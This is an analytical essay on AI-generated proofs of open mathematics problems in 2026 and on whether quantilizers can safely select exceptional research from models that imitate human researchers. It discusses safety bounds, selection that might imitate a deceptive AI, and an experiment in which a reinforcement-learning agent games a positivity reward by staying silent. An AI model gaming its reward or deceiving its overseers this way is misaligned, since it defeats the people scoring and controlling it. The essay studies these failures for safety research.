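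AlphaGo Zero reached exceptional play without learning from human games, because it could practise with a perfectly reliable measure of success. Exceptional results from a heavily trained system are therefore weak evidence about the human data it started from.

### New ideas in the proofs of autumn 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b (mod p). According to the conjecture, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. This means that no efficient method exists unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that one of its models had written, along with a version in Lean.

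The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a value as a long string so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. She called the construction "alien craziness" and thought there might also be a proof based on a more natural code.

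After studying the proof for several weeks with Khot and others, Moshkovitz described it in more familiar terms. In a talk abstract reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is an old tool, and earlier attempts to prove the conjecture with it had got stuck. Moshkovitz still considered the new code the main innovation, but experts could now see how it related to a code they knew.

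Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. This 1991 conjecture holds that waves can focus very sharply only briefly. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) describes the key step as the construction of a new auxiliary differential equation.

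On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. They concern the permanent of a matrix, which has the determinant's formula without the minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant of an n × n matrix using a number of additions and multiplications that grows as a power of n. The proofs show that no power of n bounds the number of these operations needed for the permanent.

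Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the methods in the two proofs look similar. Both compress the problem in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization constructs an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, which mathematicians had developed largely to separate the permanent from the determinant.

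The resemblance suggests that this approach was not an extremely rare output for either company's model. But OpenAI's proof came out second, and news of Anthropic's success may have helped.

### What the companies disclosed about training and search

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an "internal frontier model" produced the results of October 6, including the Unique Games proof, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The announcement doesn't describe how the model was trained. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

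Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. It classed 63% of those as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems posed. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten.

Other results took much more search. In September OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and executives said the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his work with an Anthropic researcher. If so, a human hint would have greatly narrowed the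 search. Leech and colleagues note that one of the October results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more than three hours.

Some developers add their own search software to another company's model. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, by running its own research software on an internal Claude model. Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote that he didn't know how much the software had contributed.

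An agent given a single prompt can still make many attempts at a problem, because millions of tokens leave room for a long search. Suppose it tries 1,000 approaches, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and can recognize the one that works. It will solve the problem about 9.5% of the time. A success rate of several percent is therefore compatible with a key idea that is as improbable on each attempt as move 37.

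The proofs show that a system first trained on human text can produce exceptional mathematics, and the October model's successes were not especially rare. But we can't tell from them whether a base model would produce such proofs at a usable rate, because nobody has disclosed how much the later training and the search within each run contributed. Despite the pass@k experiments, researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds solutions or only makes existing ones more common.

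A perfect imitation of human researchers might not have been enough either. No human had proved the Unique Games Conjecture in 24 years, so h for a proof must have been very low. But h varies between problems, and Aaronson thinks humans would very likely have proved his own conjecture with some more years of work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that human researchers were also making progress on Unique Games. Three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

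### Whether the base model already held the ingredients

Some evidence suggests that the models needed little beyond what they had learned from human text. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or equipped with software to search through proof strategies. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions for ten further results in August took only about $2,000 worth of tokens in total.

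Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on it. He expects language models to keep finding "easy" solutions to supposedly "hard" problems. He also thought most of the prompt behind one successful proof served only to make the model put in enough effort. If he is right, some of these proofs were rare among humans because few people looked for them, and may not have needed unusual ideas.

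One of the August results was a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already on the market could also prove this once users asked them to. He concludes that existing models had an "overhang" of proofs they could have found earlier. But those models had also been through post-training, so their success is little evidence about what a base model can do. Their users also knew by then that a proof existed.

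Other critics point to specific sources. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* argues that a passage in one of OpenAI's papers closely resembles a ten-year-old paper that OpenAI didn't cite, and that the model must have trained on the older paper. Leech and colleagues say the zeta-function proof has little originality, since its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Yet it was the first proof to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width, which would have been an exceptional result for any mathematician.

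A base model may be able to produce every step of a proof and still almost never produce them all together. Suppose a proof needs five familiar steps, and at each stage the base model produces the right one 1% of the time. It will write the whole proof about once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises the 1% to 30%, the model will succeed about once in 400 attempts. Search can help about as much. If a checker could confirm each right step before the model moved on, the original model would need about 500 tries on average, 100 for each step. A real checker such as Lean helps less, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads toward a proof.

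One of the August results, on quantum parallel repetition, gives some evidence that having the ingredients of a proof in the training data was not enough. The problem asks how quickly two players' chance of winning falls as they play more copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the AI's proof starts where his own paper left off and goes beyond it. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, made little progress on the problem, though it had probably trained on Yuen's paper too, since he worked on the problem in graduate school. A better base model, more reinforcement learning or a longer search could each explain why the newer model succeeded.

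## Selecting exceptional research from an imitation of human researchers

Heavy training and search can produce exceptional mathematics, but they don't limit how far the results depart from what a human would do. A quantilizer limits how far its outputs depart from the imitation it samples from. This limit gets looser as the outputs the quantilizer has to find get rarer, so the proposal's safety depends partly on how much of the tail the imitation keeps.

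### How the bound on harm follows

Let D(a) be the probability of an output a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Since a quantilizer multiplies no probability by more than 1/q, Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that a would cause. Designers can't measure this harm, but it is never negative, so we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all outputs:

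Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of a random draw from the base distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no strategy obeying this limit does better than a quantilizer. Designers don't know which outputs are harmful, so the limit has to hold wherever the harm lies. A strategy that gave one output a probability above D(a)/q would break the limit if all the harm lay in that output. The best permitted strategy therefore gives probability D(a)/q to each of the highest-scoring outputs until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

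On average, one in every 1/q random draws lands in the top fraction q, so a developer can approximate sampling from that fraction by drawing N = 1/q outputs and keeping the best. An output a can be selected only if at least one draw produces it, which happens with probability at most N × D(a), so the same limit applies. If q is 1 in 10,000, the developer would generate about 10,000 complete pieces of research and use one.

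MIRI warns in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer samples each of two steps from the top eighth of options, a pair of steps can become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. With ten steps, the factor can reach about a billion. To keep the bound at 1/q, which is 8 in this example, the quantilizer has to rank whole research projects instead of choosing each step separately.

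The guarantee can also fail if the score underrates some outputs. Carey considers designers who know only that the humans' actions do little net harm, on average, beyond what the score records. If some actions can do unlimited unrecorded good, others may do great harm that the good cancels out in the average. A quantilizer might then keep the harmful actions and discard the good ones, so it has no guarantee on net performance, though pure imitation still has one. A brilliant paper that the score underrates is an example of such unrecorded good.

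### What selection gains

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) asked how much a quantilizer would add to the generative model that supplies its base distribution. Taking the top fraction q of outputs is log₂(1/q) bits of selection. Each bit halves the set of outputs that remain and doubles the number of samples needed. The top 1% is 6.6 bits and the top 1 in 10,000 is 13.3. Finding a proof that the base model writes once in 10 billion attempts, like the five-step example in the previous section, would take 33 bits.

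Jermyn concluded that developers would probably gain more by training a bigger model for longer. He also doubted that the method improves safety at a given level of ability. At a small enough q, the selected text might imitate a deceptive AI system posing as a good biologist.

One commenter on the post objected that quantilizers don't have to be safer than generative models, only safer than other kinds of AI system on tasks that need little filtering. The commenter also suggested training a student model on the filtered outputs to avoid so much sampling, though somebody would still have to generate and filter the first set. This is a fair defence of quantilizers for ordinary work, but it helps less with exceptional research, which by definition needs a great deal of filtering.

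### An imitator that can't do what the human does

In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor gives an example of an imitation that very rarely succeeds. A human and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't follow the reasoning the human uses to choose each number. When the AI learns to imitate the human's distribution over filled-in grids, it produces grids that look like the human's but are usually wrong. A quantilizer that starts from this learned distribution is unlikely to solve the puzzle unless q is very low.

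Suppose a puzzle has 50 empty squares and the imitator fills each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole grid correctly about once in 194 attempts. At 80% per square, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. The humans it imitates might solve the same puzzle nearly every time, so imitation can make even a common human result rare.

Anyone can recognize the right answer by checking the finished grid. But the safety bound loosens from a factor of 194 to a factor of 70,000 as accuracy per square falls from 90% to 80%. The AI could instead solve the puzzle by its own method, but then its answers would no longer come from a distribution that people trust because it resembles human behaviour. Taylor considers objectives between imitation and maximization, but notes that they may make some answers far more likely than the imitation does, which a quantilizer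 can't do.

### A calculation with assumed rates

Suppose human researchers produce exceptional work on some problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a model trained on their work produces it a twentieth as often. Suppose also that one in 50,000 of the model's outputs is junk that scores as high as the exceptional work and higher than everything else. Nobody has measured any of these rates for research.

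| | Model matches the human rate | Model underweights it twentyfold |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional outputs per million | 100 | 5 |
| Junk with top scores, per million | 20 | 20 |
| Exceptional share of the top scorers | 83% | 20% |
| Average draws per exceptional output | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Without junk, a quantilizer that returned only exceptional work would need a q of 1 in 10,000 with the accurate model and 1 in 200,000 with the second model. The second model would therefore need twenty times as many samples, and its bound on harm would be twenty times higher. With the junk, four out of five of the second model's top-scoring outputs are worthless or harmful. Shrinking q further doesn't help, because the score can't separate junk from exceptional work. If the junk scores slightly higher, a smaller q increases its share of the outputs.

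With a more cautious q of 1 in 1,000, the accurate model produces exceptional work 10% of the time and the other model does so 0.5% of the time. Each model produces the junk 2% of the time.

Experts could inspect the top scorers. If they could reliably recognize exceptional work, they would need to look at only five on average to find some, which is little work compared with generating 200,000 drafts. But their inspection is also a form of selection, so the output they accept was one in 200,000 under the model, and the bound on harm is still a factor of 200,000.

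### Whether the human record contains the behaviour

A model can learn exceptional research only from records that contain it or its ingredients. Papers usually leave out failed attempts and much of the reasoning that led to the result. Developers could record researchers at work instead, but this would produce a much smaller dataset. If 1 in 10,000 projects is exceptional, a dataset of 5,000 complete projects has only a 39% chance of including at least one.

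The records also need to cover many people, because an accurate model of one researcher in one situation might predict nearly the same plan every time. Variety in the plans has to come from differences between researchers, or from chance, such as which idea someone thought of first.

### Whether the model keeps it

Some distortions found in other settings are about as large as the assumed factor of twenty. Kar found one of about fifteenfold for rare tokens, and Haase and colleagues found one of about thirty-sixfold for high creativity scores. Neither study measured research, so the agreement is a coincidence.

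The other experiments don't give the factor either. LeBrun and colleagues' rare sentences were not especially good, the pass@k studies tracked solutions far more common than 1 in 10,000, and the studies of AI research ideas didn't estimate how often models match the best human ideas. Even the direction is uncertain, because rewarding correct answers can make a rare correct solution more common.

Measuring the factor directly would be very expensive. At the assumed rates, experts would have to judge 2 million drafts from the model and 100,000 projects by human researchers to find ten exceptional outputs from each. A cheaper study could compare how often models and people reach the top 10%, the top 1% and the top 0.1% of human research, to see whether the ratio falls as the standard rises, though extending that trend to exceptional work would still be a guess.

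### Whether the score recognizes it

Human and AI raters both tend to favour typical text. Scientists preferred ideas close to their own, and reviewers who saw only proposals overrated the AI-written ones. If the score ranks exceptional work just below the cutoff, the quantilizer never returns it, no matter how often the model produces it.

In mathematics, proof checkers remove much of the junk but don't rank the valid proofs. If 1% of a model's outputs are valid proofs and 1 in 200,000 outputs is a brilliant one, only 0.05% of the valid proofs are brilliant. Ranking matters less for a famous open problem, where any valid proof would be exceptional.

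*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains a theorem about choosing when a few scores are wrong. An agent picks at random among the states of the world whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold. In the worst case, every corrupt state has a high observed reward but a true reward of zero. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the right threshold admits about the top 3% of states. At most about 3% of those are corrupt, and the agent loses no more than about 0.06 of the possible reward.

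The theorem relies on high rewards being fairly common. If we apply the same rule when 1 in 50,000 outputs is junk, the agent should choose among the top 0.45% of outputs. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is exceptional, exceptional work would make up about 2% of that group, and if 1 in 200,000 is, only 0.1%. Selection this mild protects well against junk but will usually return merely good research.

### Whether the bound still means anything

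A bound of 200,000 times the base distribution's expected harm is useful only if that harm is tiny. Suppose one research plan in a billion from the base distribution would cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe per choice is then at most 1 in 100,000 when q is 1 in 10,000, and at most 1 in 5,000 when q is 1 in 200,000. If the original rate were one in a million, the bounds would be 1% and 20%. The real risk could be much lower than these upper limits, but designers who can't measure the harm have only these limits to rely on.

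Taylor et al. (2016) consider the main problem with quantilizers to be the difficulty of finding a distribution whose top 1% will probably solve the task while a random draw from it is still safe. At the assumed human rate, exceptional research makes up only 1% of the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* adds that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure, so good results at one value of q are weak evidence that a lower value is safe.

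Imitating researchers poses an extra problem when the research is on AI, because AI researchers write programs that maximize things every day and an imitation of them would too. MIRI's announcement suggests that a quantilizer could avoid building a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution, but under this one it would be ordinary. *Embedded Agency* makes the related point that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass on its own restraint to the systems it builds.

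### Asking for skilled work directly

A developer could condition the model on skill instead of sampling widely and discarding nearly everything. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks describes one way to do this with a decision transformer, a model trained on sequences of actions, observations and rewards, such as recordings of people playing the video game Breakout. When a user conditions it on a high score, it imitates a person who is about to get one.

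If the model learned this perfectly, conditioning on a score in the top fraction q would give exactly the quantilizer's distribution, because the definition of conditional probability also divides by q. The developer would need one draw instead of 1/q, but the bound on harm would be no tighter. The model would also have to learn the top of the range from very few examples, since only 100 of a million papers are in the top 1 in 10,000. Most text has no score, although a phrase such as "Nobel Prize-winning research" works as a rough label.

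Carey's experiments tested a simple form of this idea. He ranked human demonstrations by a misleading score, trained models on only the top fraction, and compared them with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three. On a task with a hopping robot, the model trained on the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball data had 380 recordings, so the top 1% was about four recordings.

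Conditioning would help most if the model can already do exceptional work but usually imitates average authors. Exceptional work is then rare because of the mix of authors being imitated, and naming the right kind of author makes it more common. Conditioning would do little for the Sudoku imitator, which lacks the method, because labeling a grid as an expert's doesn't show which number goes where. The word-game experiments, in which asking for a famous genius lowered models' scores, suggest that a prompt may also bring out a stereotype of skill rather than skill itself.

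### Starting from a base model

Post-training causes much of the loss of variety in language models, so a developer might skip it. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* proposes using a base model as the trusted distribution. It says this should already be easy to build but would probably perform too poorly to be useful.

The evidence fits both halves of that comment. A bound relative to a plain imitation of human text is easier to interpret than one relative to a model changed by reinforcement learning, but base models often fail at tasks that their post-trained versions do easily. If reinforcement learning made exceptional work a hundred times more common, q could be a hundred times larger. The developer would then have to show that sampling from the trained model is about as safe as sampling from the base model, which can't be established by using a quantilizer.

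### Raising the standard gradually

Marks's main proposal, online generative modelling, starts with a model trained on human examples. In each round of further training, the developer conditions the model on reaching, say, the 95th percentile of past scores and adds its new outputs to the training data, so the 95th percentile rises as the outputs improve. Marks expects that a model trained without these extra rounds would stay near the level of the best humans. That level would be enough for the proposal considered here, if the model could reach it.

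Marks argues, with limited confidence, that this should be safer than ordinary reinforcement learning. The human examples reflect values that the score omits. If nobody in the recordings ever knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so even when the score would reward it. The model would also give a new, harmful strategy a low probability at first, and the strategy might take many rounds to become common, which would give people time to notice it.

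Gradual selection needs fewer samples but doesn't preserve the original bound. Selecting the top 5% once makes an output at most 20 times as likely. If each round trains only on the previous round's selection, the limit relative to the human data grows to 400 after two rounds, 8,000 after three and 160,000 after four, close to the 200,000 that direct selection needed. Marks suggests keeping half of the training data human. That slows the growth, but the selected 5% can still come entirely from the model's own half, so each round can multiply an output's probability by about ten.

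The early rounds would also probably contain no exceptional work. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, a round of 10,000 drafts has a 5% chance of including any. The model would have to reach exceptional work by way of merely good research, which may not lead there. Bad drafts that score well would become more common along with the good ones, and Qiao and colleagues' result suggests that repeated filtering would narrow the distribution around whatever scores highest.

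In the comments on Jermyn's post, Marks suggested asking only for the work of a "pretty good" biologist while letting the model's standard for pretty good biology rise gradually. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but he was not much reassured, because a continuous path could lead from an average human to a dangerous system.

### Probability on things no human would do

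All these replies assume that the learned distribution is about as safe as the people it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that it may not be, even if the imitator learns as well as possible from its data. In a new situation, the data don't determine what the human would do, so a careful imitator has to leave some probability on actions the human would never take. An optimizer can then select those actions.

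Their proof uses an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every computable theory of the human's behaviour, with more weight on shorter theories. For any theory, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts behaviour that maximizes the score. No past data can distinguish the two. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the second theory keeps at least about a millionth of the first one's weight, however much data the imitator has seen. More data only makes the simplest unprecedented events more complex, and does so extremely slowly.

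Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Reinforcement learning could move the agent away from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats of reverse KL divergence over the whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With the 10-nat limit, it did so less consistently. Ten nats roughly corresponds to behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the base model, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

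These budgets are close to what the worked example needs. A quantilizer's reverse KL from its base distribution is ln(1/q), or 9.2 nats for a q of 1 in 10,000 and 12.2 nats for 1 in 200,000. The comparison isn't exact, because a KL budget limits an average while a quantilizer limits every output separately, and because the experiment used reinforcement learning. Silence is also a much simpler behaviour than a harmful research plan. Still, the result suggests that a base model can give far too much probability to simple, inhuman behaviour, and a quantilizer's bound doesn't correct that.

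Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" imitator. It keeps a set of theories that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. If the true theory is in the set, no action gets more probability than the human would give it, so a bound relative to the imitator also holds relative to the human. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

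This remedy would probably make exceptional research even rarer. Suppose three plausible theories give an unusual line of argument probabilities of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The pessimistic imitator uses 1 in a billion, even if the first theory is right. It would instead ask for help where the theories disagree, which is likely to happen often in unusual research. In Cohen and colleagues' analysis, these requests become rarer as the imitator sees more of what the human does.
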